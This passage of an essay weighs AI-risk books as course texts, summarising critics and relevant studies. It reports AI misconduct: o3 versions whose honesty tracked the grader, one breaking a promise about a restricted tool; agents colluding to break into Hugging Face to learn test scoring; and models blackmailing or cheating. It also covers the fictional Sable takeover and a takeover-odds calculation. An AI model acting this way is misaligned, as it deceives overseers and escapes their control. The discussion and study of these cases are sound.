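Højmark and colleagues found that the gap tended to grow from the early versions to the late ones, while comparisons that didn't involve the grader changed little. In one honesty test, a model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then found it needed the tool to finish its task. Here too, the late version's honesty depended far more than the early version's on what it believed the grader rewarded. To check the measure, the researchers applied it to an open model that others had deliberately trained to cheat for reward. Its average gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model.

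The o3 versions were unfinished models that OpenAI never released in that form, and the beliefs were artificial. The result also doesn't show whether a model seeks approval for its own sake or as a means to something else. No model in the study took control of its graders. Still, the late versions often did what they believed the grader rewarded, even when users or developers wanted the opposite. A model like that might pass an honesty test only because it believes the test rewards honesty.

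### What reviewers thought

James McConnachie, reviewing Russell's *Human Compatible* in *The Times*, called the technical parts "too difficult" and the philosophical ones "too easy", and complained that Russell sidesteps consciousness. In the *Church Times*, Vernon quoted Russell's remark that people will need to become good at being human, but found little in the book about what that would involve. David Leslie, in *Nature*, called the book's account of intelligence "dizzyingly inconsistent".

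McConnachie is right about chapter 8, which uses game theory that many first-year students would struggle to follow without a lecture. Most of the rest is fairly easy to read. The complaint about consciousness is weaker, because Russell's argument concerns what machines do, and a machine needn't feel anything to disable its off switch. Vernon's point is fair, but it applies to Russell's discussion of work and automation in chapter 4, not to his argument about control.

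Leslie also ridiculed Russell's examples, such as a domestic robot that cooks the family cat to feed a hungry child, and asked where the intelligence was. This criticism has aged better. Current chatbots would spot the mistake, as they would with Bostrom's paralysed smiles, so the cat is now a poor illustration, and the broken promise in Højmark's experiment would be a better one.

The economist Robin Hanson made a different objection in his review, *Russell's Human Compatible*. He thought Russell was asking a whole field to abandon its methods on very little evidence, and compared this to warning about nuclear weapons in 1500. He preferred to wait until engineers knew what the dangerous systems would look like. Russell had made this reply easier by guessing that superintelligence was about eighty years away. Researchers already have systems to experiment on, so Russell's guess now looks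 much too long and Hanson's advice to wait has aged badly.

*Are Humans ‘Human Compatible’?* is more favourable and recommends the book to all social scientists. A commenter there asks why only human preferences should count. Russell's answer is that people care about animals, so a machine that serves people will take animals into account. This is unlikely to satisfy anyone who thinks people care too little about animals.

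*The Alignment Problem* had an easier reception. When the *New York Times* chose the five best books on AI in 2024, it said that anyone reading only one should read this one, according to Polhemus. Cathy O'Neil, who wrote a well-known book on unfair algorithms, and Jaan Tallinn, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, both endorse the book on Christian's website. An author's website won't include bad reviews, but few books on AI please both of these readers.

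### What to add, and which chapters to assign

Russell's afterword is in the British reissue of 28 September 2023, which CHAI announced in *Human Compatible has been Reissued in the UK in 2023* (2023). All ten chapters begin on the same pages as in the 2019 edition, so Russell probably changed little in them, and students with different editions can still use the same page numbers. The afterword covers events only up to 2023, before the experiments on o3. *The Alignment Problem* has no comparable update. Christian has moved from reporting to research, and completed an Oxford doctorate on models of human preference in 2026.

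With either book, an instructor needs to add about one class on how developers train a language model, from predicting text to learning from human ratings and automatic tests. Højmark's blog post is short enough to assign for that class. With Russell's book, Carey's example with the wrong sign takes about ten minutes at a blackboard and prevents students from treating the off-switch result as a general guarantee. The main gap in Christian's book is agents that work for hours on a computer, which didn't exist when he wrote it.

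*Human Compatible*:

| Chapter | Verdict | Reason, or what to add |
|---|---|---|
| 1. If we succeed | Usable with an update | The question is the same, but the coming technologies have arrived |
| 2. Intelligence in humans and machines | Usable as it stands | A clear introduction to rational choice and utility |
| 3. How might AI progress in the future? | Historical interest | Lists breakthroughs still missing in 2019 |
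| 4. Misuses of AI | Usable with an update | Add current fake video and AI-assisted hacking |
| 5. Overly intelligent AI | Usable as it stands | Easier than the matching chapters of *Superintelligence* |
| 6. The not-so-great AI debate | Usable with an update | Add a sceptic in the sceptic's own words |
| 7. AI: a different approach | Usable as it stands | The three principles, and the best single chapter to assign |
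| 8. Provably beneficial AI | Usable with an update | Add Carey's example and the o3 experiment |
| 9. Complications: us | Usable as it stands | Good for philosophy and economics students |
| 10. Problem solved? | Usable with an update | Add AI laws passed since 2019 |
| Appendices A–D | Usable as they stand | Optional background on older methods that still matter |
| Afterword (2023) | Usable with an update | Add reasoning models and agents |

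*The Alignment Problem*:

| Chapter | Verdict | Reason, or what to add |
|---|---|---|
| Prologue and introduction | Usable as it stands | Short, and includes the boat that never finishes |
| 1. Representation | Usable with an update | Add how language models learn from text |
| 2. Fairness | Usable as it stands | The best single chapter to assign, with the table above |
| 3. Transparency | Usable with an update | Add tools that read a language model's internal states |
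| 4. Reinforcement | Usable as it stands | The history of psychology hasn't changed |
| 5. Shaping | Usable as it stands | Pair with the boat-race calculation |
| 6. Curiosity | Historical interest | Mostly about agents that play video games |
| 7. Imitation | Usable with an update | Add chatbots, which begin by imitating human writing |
| 8. Inference | Usable with an update | Follow the backflip with ChatGPT and the o3 experiment |
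| 9. Uncertainty | Usable with an update | Add the objections to the off-switch result |
| Conclusion | Usable with an update | Ask which of its open problems remain open |

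## Whether a book written to persuade can serve as a course text

All five books contain chapters that push students towards a conclusion. This is a different problem from an outdated chapter, which an instructor can supplement with a class on language models. The authors differ greatly, though, in what they want readers to believe and how sure they are of it.

### What each book asks readers to conclude

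| Book | Conclusion | How certain the author is | Where opponents get an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Superintelligence* | Solve the control problem before anyone builds a superintelligence | Hedged throughout; the preface warns that many points are probably wrong | In passing, seldom under a critic's name |
| *Life 3.0* | Everyone should help choose the future | Open about dates and outcomes | Chapter 1, which sorts the rival camps |
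| *Human Compatible* | Engineers should stop giving machines fixed objectives | Sure of the diagnosis, hopeful about the cure | Chapter 6, with opponents named and quoted |
| *The Alignment Problem* | Machines already fail to do what people mean, and this could get worse | Mostly reports other people's views | Within chapters, as researchers disagree |
| *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | Governments must stop the race to superintelligence worldwide | Nearly certain of the outcome, unsure of the date and route | Chapters 5 and 6, and a long online supplement |

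The hedging in *Superintelligence* can protect its argument, because a student can't refute a claim that something "might" happen, even though Bostrom's caution makes the book look like the safest choice. Russell chooses which of his opponents' arguments to quote. Christian hardly argues at all, so he influences readers through his choice of interviewees. Yudkowsky and Soares put their conclusion on the cover, which makes their book the hardest of the five to present as a neutral text and probably the easiest to argue with.

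The book's title leaves out a condition. *AI ethics: if someone builds it, will we all die?*, a page on the University of Texas teaching site Ethics Unwrapped, quotes the full thesis, which covers only a superintelligence built "using anything remotely like current techniques", not every possible one. Mowshowitz, who mostly agrees with the book, would still add "probably" before "dies".

### AIs are grown

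The first premise, from chapter 2, is that engineers train an AI and don't design its behaviour. The online *Resources for Chapter 2* adds that many assumptions people make about other inventions therefore don't hold for AIs.

Few critics deny this, but Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) argue in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that it does not make AI unmanageable. They founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work, so they have a commercial interest in the answer. They point out that language models became far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 without anyone discovering a "solution" to alignment. OpenAI released models, watched what went wrong and fixed it, much as manufacturers made cars and planes safer.

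Yudkowsky and Soares answer this kind of argument in *Will there be warning shots?*, another page of the supplement. After a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967, NASA's engineers could trace the probable cause to worn wiring near a leaky coolant line because they understood every component. When a chatbot misbehaves, its developer retrains it until the behaviour becomes rare, but nobody finds the specific fault that caused it.

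Both sides describe the same practice but disagree about whether patches that work on a chatbot would hold in a far more capable system, which depends on the later premises. An instructor can teach this premise as fact, though perhaps not from this book. *Review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* says the book lacks the detailed account of how modern AI works that the reviewer had expected.

### Training and goals

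The second premise is that training won't give an AI the goals its makers intend. Chapter 4 supports it by comparing training to evolution, which left people with a taste for sweeteners.

Barnett and colleagues think natural selection is the wrong comparison for gradient descent. Natural selection can change only the genome, which holds very little of what is in a brain and nothing that a person learns in life. Gradient descent adjusts every number in the network that will act, which makes it more like a child's learning than like evolution. The effects of upbringing are fairly predictable. Someone raised where everybody condemns lending at interest will probably condemn it too. *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* proposes an intermediate comparison, to a breeder who selects for particular traits.

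The philosopher Will MacAskill raised a related objection in a short review on Twitter. Rob Bensinger, a colleague of the book's authors, answered him in *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Bensinger agrees that engineers have tools evolution lacked, and says the authors discuss the differences. He thinks the comparison with evolution only illustrates that the link between a training target and what a mind ends up wanting is complicated.

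Bensinger also restates the argument without appealing to evolution. Training for success tends to produce many internal drives that balance out under training conditions. Today's models already show signs of such conflicting drives, and companies' fixes hide them without removing the cause. His example is safeguards that fail as soon as a user switches to Portuguese.

Another objection is that AIs learn from human writing and so should pick up human values. In the supplement's page on human data, Yudkowsky and Soares agree that this helps, but not much. They compare it to monkeys at typewriters, who are vastly more likely to produce the first act of *Hamlet* than all of Shakespeare, but still won't produce it. The example is unfortunate, because a language model trained on *Hamlet* can recite it. Their point is about drives, not words, but the analogy holds only if training hits its target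 by luck alone, which is the point in dispute.

Barnett and colleagues' most serious charge is that no evidence could count against the theory. Chapter 4 has a fictional dialogue of about 800 words between two aliens and more than 1,400 words about an invented AI called Mink, but "effectively zero" research on whether real models have alien motives. The supplement does list six kinds of evidence, including models that blackmailed people in tests, cheated on coding tasks or fed users' delusions, but Barnett and colleagues reply that these are all recognisably human failings. The supplement gives little weight to models' good behaviour because developers trained them to seem friendly. Barnett and colleagues compare this to suspecting that a colleague who brings cookies to the office is planning to poison everyone.

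The comparison with the colleague is too quick. People have a lifetime's experience of colleagues, and nobody selected this one from thousands for seeming nice. But the underlying complaint is fair, as a small calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose a class gives the alien-drives theory a 50 per cent chance. It expects a serious incident in a given year with a probability of 90 per cent if the theory is true and 60 per cent if it's false. After an incident, the theory's chance rises to

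(0.5 × 0.9)/(0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 60 per cent

and after a year without one, it falls to 20 per cent. Anyone who counts the incidents has to count the quiet years too. Students could try to supply those two probabilities for each side, which neither side has made easy.

### Strange goals and human survival

An AI with odd goals isn't necessarily dangerous, so the authors need a third premise, that its goals would conflict with human survival. They expect an AI to kill people as a side effect of pursuing something else, not out of hatred. According to *Resources for Chapter 5*, the chapter addresses the hopes that an AI would discover morality, keep people as trading partners or leave them alone in a large universe.

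The best reply to this premise comes from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, he treats the premise as one of the book's central arguments and thinks it has "real force". He agrees that alien motives, and even human motives with small flaws, would be a problem in a system that pursues long-term goals as hard as it can. But he says engineers don't have to build such a system. They could aim for one that follows instructions safely, and its motives could be quite strange as long as it reliably rejected dangerous options. He is most hopeful about AIs of intermediate ability, which could then help people make stronger ones safe.

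Suppose an AI accountant is alien but harmless: it has an odd fondness for round numbers but won't break a rule to get them. Yudkowsky and Soares would ask what happens when a much more capable version finds options that no rule anticipated. Bensinger makes this point against MacAskill, who had called current models imperfectly aligned but not catastrophically misaligned. Bensinger writes that developers want systems that advance science at enormous speed, and that such systems will keep finding new options.

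MacAskill also suggested that a misaligned AI might be averse to risk and prefer a deal with people to a gamble on taking over. To put invented numbers on this, let the AI value a share *s* of the world's resources at √*s*, so that each extra bit matters less. People offer it a guaranteed 10 per cent. A takeover succeeds with probability *p* and gives it everything, while failure gives it nothing. It prefers the takeover when

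*p* > √0.1 ≈ 0.32

An AI indifferent to risk would gamble whenever *p* exceeded 0.10, so MacAskill is right that risk aversion helps. But *p* rises as the AI gets more capable, and at some point it passes the risk-averse AI's threshold of 0.32. Bensinger adds that leaving people in charge is also risky for the AI, since they could build a rival. If it expects only an even chance of keeping its 10 per cent, the threshold falls to 0.16. A deal of this kind could give people more time, and the value of that time depends on how they use it.

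### Whether humans would lose

The fourth premise is that people would lose a conflict with a superintelligence. *Resources for Chapter 6* lists doubts that the chapter addresses, such as how a program stuck inside a computer could threaten anybody. Most serious critics accept that a vastly superior opponent would win, but question whether people would be unprepared when they first faced one.

Yudkowsky and Soares divide the future into a time before an AI could kill everyone and a time after. They argue that engineers can test their methods only in the first period, but the methods must work on the first try in the second. Barnett and colleagues see no reason for such a sharp line. They note that Microsoft is too powerful for anyone to switch off easily but far from able to conquer the world, and say AIs will pass through a similar stage, in which people can observe problems and correct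 them. Collier, in *More Was Possible*, similarly argues that if progress is continuous, people get more than one try. MacAskill complains that Yudkowsky and Soares skip the crucial period, in which people could use each generation of AI to help align the next.

Bensinger replies with the analogy of a general who receives one new soldier a day. The army grows slowly, but there is still a first day on which a coup would succeed, and tests of the general's loyalty before that day may not predict what he does afterwards. Max Harms, another of the authors' colleagues, also disputes that slow progress gives people more than one chance in *Contra Collier on IABIED*.

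A student might object that most generals who could stage a coup never do. The book's best answer is that generals are human, so the argument again depends on the second premise. The comparison to a general is frightening if AIs' motives are as unpredictable as chapter 4 claims, but much less so if Barnett and colleagues are right about training.

*Won't there be early warnings researchers can use to identify problems?* also argues that people probably wouldn't use the middle period well. Its example is the *Titan* submersible, which carried sensors to monitor its hull. In July 2022 the sensors recorded a lasting change after passengers heard a loud bang. The company kept diving, and the hull imploded in June 2023, killing everyone aboard. The company had the measurements but no theory of what they meant. This is a good argument against relying on monitoring alone, but it doesn't establish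 that AI researchers will learn nothing from monitoring their systems. As one comment on Harms's post notes, without a sudden jump in ability the case may be plausible, but it's hard to see how it could be certain.

### A worldwide stop

The last step in the argument is to recommend that governments halt the race to superintelligence everywhere. This depends on the further claim that nothing less would work. MacAskill called the proposal extremely unlikely to happen and possibly harmful, since stopping the leaders would let others catch up and could leave more competitors in the race when it resumed. He also thought it distracted from more practical measures. Bensinger replied that calling a policy unlikely can help make it so. He added that the authors do not object to self-driving cars or narrow medical AI.

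The supplement is more modest than the book's title. In *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, Yudkowsky and Soares say they aren't experts in international law and offer "first-draft ideas". *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* describes its numerical thresholds as guesses.

In his reply, Bensinger took MacAskill's short review as more or less telling governments to sit back, but apologised in case he had misunderstood. MacAskill later admitted that he had worded one sentence poorly, and explained that he puts the risk of an AI takeover at between 1 and 40 per cent and favours doing many helpful things at once, including slowing down at the critical stage. A class that read only the review or only the reply would have misunderstood what the two disagree about.

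Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, told Bensinger that weaker claims would be enough for most decisions, but that the book emphasised a stronger claim and failed to justify it. Some arithmetic supports him. If a reader is 90 per cent confident in each of the first four premises, given the ones before it, the chance that all four hold is 0.9⁴, or about 66 per cent. To be 95 per cent sure of the conclusion, the reader would need almost 99 per cent confidence in each.

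Readers can misuse this sort of multiplication, for instance by forgetting that disaster could come some other way. It can also be used against optimists. Bensinger lists what would have to go right on his reading of MacAskill's view, and doubts that anyone could be more than 90 per cent sure of all of it. A 10 per cent chance of ruin would still be a very good reason to worry, but it is a weaker claim than the one on the book's cover.

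Other reviewers reached similar verdicts. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, considers the thesis unproven. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* separates the book's stated premises from its implicit ones and finds that the book proves less than it asserts. Collier complains of premises "that aren't fully explained". A review in the newsletter *Transformer* calls the message important but the book "such a chore to read".

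### Sable and the online supplement

The middle part of the book is a story in which a company called Galvanic trains an AI named Sable and gives it a large collection of mathematics problems. Sable reasons in strings of numbers that people can't read, develops aims nobody intended, spreads beyond the company's control and eventually helps cause a pandemic that comes in several waves. An instructor short of time could use the 40-minute video version by AI in Context, which has published a list of the changes it made to simplify the plot.

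*Resources for Part II* says that the scenario "isn't a prediction" and compares the future to a journey whose destination is easier to foresee than its route. *Why did you pick this setup?* adds that the case rests on the arguments in the first part, and that ten or a hundred stories would have been more convincing than one. Relying on one story is a weakness, since it can't show that all routes end in the same place. The supplement's list of questions includes both why Galvanic is so careful and why it isn't careful enough.

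Still, some of the story's details came from real systems. According to Bensinger, Sable's 16-hour run is based on the behaviour of OpenAI's o3. The story also doesn't depend on runaway self-improvement, because Sable's abilities plateau at around human level.

The book invites unpersuaded readers to write an equally detailed story in which everything goes well. This would make an excellent assignment, because students would have to decide who notices the first problem, what that person does about it, and why a competitor doesn't carry on anyway.

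An instructor who assigns chapters without the supplement leaves out much of the authors' evidence and most of their caution. At King's, where students read excerpts from chapter 4, the list of six kinds of evidence would have been useful. The supplement is free online, but it adds hundreds of pages of argument from the same side.

### The book a year later

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated with one another and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored.

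The break-in is better evidence for the second premise than anything in the book, because large numbers of agents cooperated on it even though OpenAI hadn't asked for it. Barnett and colleagues remark that people give AIs new powers every day and rarely, if ever, catch them plotting to kill everyone. That is still true, but the break-in weakens their point because it is a serious case of AIs plotting to do something else.

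The agents' motive, however, fits the critics' view at least as well. Barnett and colleagues had named reward hacking among the most plausible future risks, and wanting to know how a test is scored isn't very alien, since many students want to know the same thing. The agents had no evident plan to take over, and people survived and investigated them.

In August 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares wrote that they expected warning shots to be unclear and responses to be weak, and they described the reaction to earlier signs as "a collective shrug". The response to this incident was stronger. OpenAI itself called the break-in a "warning shot", and California sued the company in November, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI* (2026). But no government has stopped the AI race, so Yudkowsky and Soares can reasonably say that events so far have supported their pessimism.

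Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic reported the best evidence on the other side in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026). They trained older Claude models to advise people facing ethical dilemmas. The models' misbehaviour then fell to about zero on a test in which they faced fictional dilemmas themselves. Giving advice is a different task from resisting temptation, so the effect of the training carried over from one to the other. Training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow and on stories about AIs behaving well also helped. If training regularly generalised like this, "you don't get what you train for" would be an exaggeration.

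But when the researchers trained models directly on cases resembling the test, their test scores improved but their results on separate audits didn't. This is the kind of shallow patch Bensinger describes. The paper's good result also comes from older models in artificial situations, and newer models often identify situations as possible tests. A class could use the paper to argue for either side, which makes it a good companion to chapter 4.

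### Partisan texts and neutral teaching

Philosophy instructors often assign one-sided texts. In "Famine, Affluence, and Morality" (1972), Peter Singer argues that people in rich countries must give away far more than they do. Judith Jarvis Thomson's "A Defense of Abortion" (1971) states its position in its title. Instructors value these papers because a student who dislikes the conclusion has to find the premise that fails. Politics courses assign *The Communist Manifesto*, which ends with a call to revolution, without anyone assuming that the lecturer wants to convert students to communism.

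Yudkowsky and Soares' book can serve the same purpose, and it has the advantage that most of its critics are alive and still debating it. Reconstructing its argument would be hard work for students. Thomson laid out her premises in a few pages, but Barnett and colleagues complain that Yudkowsky and Soares never clearly state theirs.

The book differs from Singer's work and the *Manifesto* in important ways. Students can test Singer's main principle by thinking about cases, such as a child drowning in a shallow pond, but they can't test by reflection whether gradient descent produces hidden drives. They have to trust somebody, and many specialists think the book's authors are wrong. The *Manifesto* also dates from 1848, while these authors are campaigning now and want readers to join them.

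A strong remedy can also put students off the whole subject. MacAskill describes failing to persuade a potential donor who could have doubled philanthropic spending on AI safety. The donor refused because they equated AI safety with stopping AI, which they thought was a "dumb idea". Students who meet the subject through a demand for a global ban may make the same mistake. MacAskill also worries that readers who accept the danger will become defeatist if they decide the only remedy is impossible.

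Academic norms don't forbid assigning a book written to persuade. The American Association of University Professors' 1915 *Declaration of Principles* says that teachers needn't hide their own opinions, but should fairly set out "the divergent opinions of other investigators" and train students to think for themselves rather than supply "ready-made conclusions". The association's 1940 statement warns against introducing controversial material unrelated to the subject, and a comment added in 1970 explains that this wasn't meant to discourage controversy as such. By this standard, a book on AI risk belongs in a course on AI or political theory, but not in one on organic chemistry.

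Max Weber took a stricter view in his 1917 lecture "Science as a Vocation", objecting to professors who preach politics in the lecture hall, where students have to listen and can't answer back. His objection is to the teacher's conduct, however, and a seminar that critically examines an author's argument does almost the opposite of preaching. An instructor is most likely to break Weber's rule unintentionally when grading. Good essays for and against the second premise have to receive the same mark, and students need to believe that they will.

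The philosopher of education Michael Hand has proposed that teachers should leave a question open when reasonable people, looking at the evidence, can hold more than one answer. By this test, instructors using this book can teach its premise that AIs are grown, because hardly anyone who knows the field denies it. They should leave open whether training produces alien goals and whether people would get more than one try. Treating all five steps of the book's argument as equally doubtful would mislead students nearly as badly as treating them all as settled.

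Campus-wide readings raise the separate issue of institutional neutrality. The University of Chicago's Kalven Report (1967) held that a university should stay neutral so that its individual professors and students can be the critics. A college that gives every new student a book with a political demand in its title comes closer to taking a side than a lecturer who assigns it does. Bowdoin avoided most of this difficulty by choosing Brian Christian's book.

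### What persuasive reading does to opinions

Critics often say that books on extinction distract people from the harm AI already does. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested this with 10,800 people, mostly Americans. Participants in the main groups each read five headlines with short introductions, which ChatGPT had rewritten from real news in the style of the *New York Times*. One group read about catastrophic risks, another about immediate harms and a third about benefits. A control group read nothing. Participants then rated what AI was capable of, how likely various outcomes were and how much they would matter.

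The table gives the effect of the catastrophe headlines compared with no headlines.

| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28 | | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18 | | +0.12, not significant |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | | +0.36, not significant | +0.07, not significant |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | | −0.42, borderline | +0.11, not significant |

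The headlines made people rate AI as more capable of catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The only result that looks like distraction is a drop of 0.42 in the second study, and it did not reappear in the larger third study. Participants thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones, whatever they had read. The paper's title slightly overstates these mixed results, but the claim that reading about extinction makes people stop caring about bias now needs better evidence.

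*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), which tested messages on 1,063 people, approaches AI risk from a campaigner's point of view. It argues that talk of extinction hasn't produced lasting public action, partly because people avoid thinking about death, and that messages about jobs, relationships or mental health raise concern more. An instructor isn't trying to mobilise anyone, so a weak response to talk of extinction might even be reassuring. That response also suggests that some students will find the most alarming book the least absorbing.

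Neither study provides much evidence about how a term's reading affects students. Reading five headlines takes a few minutes, while a course involves weeks of argument, with classmates, critics and a teacher who sets the grades. Hoes and Gilardi also measured opinions immediately after the reading, and worrying about a danger is different from accepting a five-step argument about it.

In *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?*, Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020) assigned 1,332 students in large philosophy classes to a unit on either the ethics of eating meat or charitable giving. Each group read one philosophical article, could watch a video and spent 50 minutes in discussion. Afterwards, 43 per cent of the meat group agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, against 29 per cent of the other group. Campus receipts showed that the share of the meat group's larger food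 purchases containing meat fell from 52 to 45 per cent, while the other group's share stayed at 52. A unit built around one partisan article can therefore change what students think and what food they buy, though the study couldn't determine whether the article, the video or the discussion caused the change.

The other study, *Reading a book can change your mind, but only some changes last for a year* (Hormes, Rozin and colleagues, 2013), followed students whose university had chosen a whole trade book, Michael Pollan's *The Omnivore's Dilemma*, for campus-wide reading. Readers and non-readers had substantially different views of organic food, meat, corporations and farm subsidies. A year later most of the difference had gone, although readers were still more opposed to subsidies and more likely to think the food supply was getting worse. Students were not randomly assigned to read the book,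 so some of the original difference may have come from who chose to finish it.

Stories may persuade differently from arguments, which matters for the Sable scenario. Green and Brock (2000), in *The role of transportation in the persuasiveness of public narratives*, had people read a story about a psychiatric patient who kills a child in a shopping mall. The more absorbed readers were, the more their beliefs matched the story and the fewer false notes they noticed. Labelling the story fact or fiction made little difference. Telling students that the scenario isn't a prediction may therefore do less than its authors hope, and asking them to hunt for false notes would probably do more.

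Beliefs about what to eat may also be easier to shift than beliefs about extinction, or they may be harder, since students eat every day and have habits to defend. An instructor could easily measure the shift in a course on AI risk by asking students to write down anonymously, before the first chapter and again after the last critic, how likely they think each of the four premises is. The instructor could also have a second section of the course read the critics first, to see how much the order matters.
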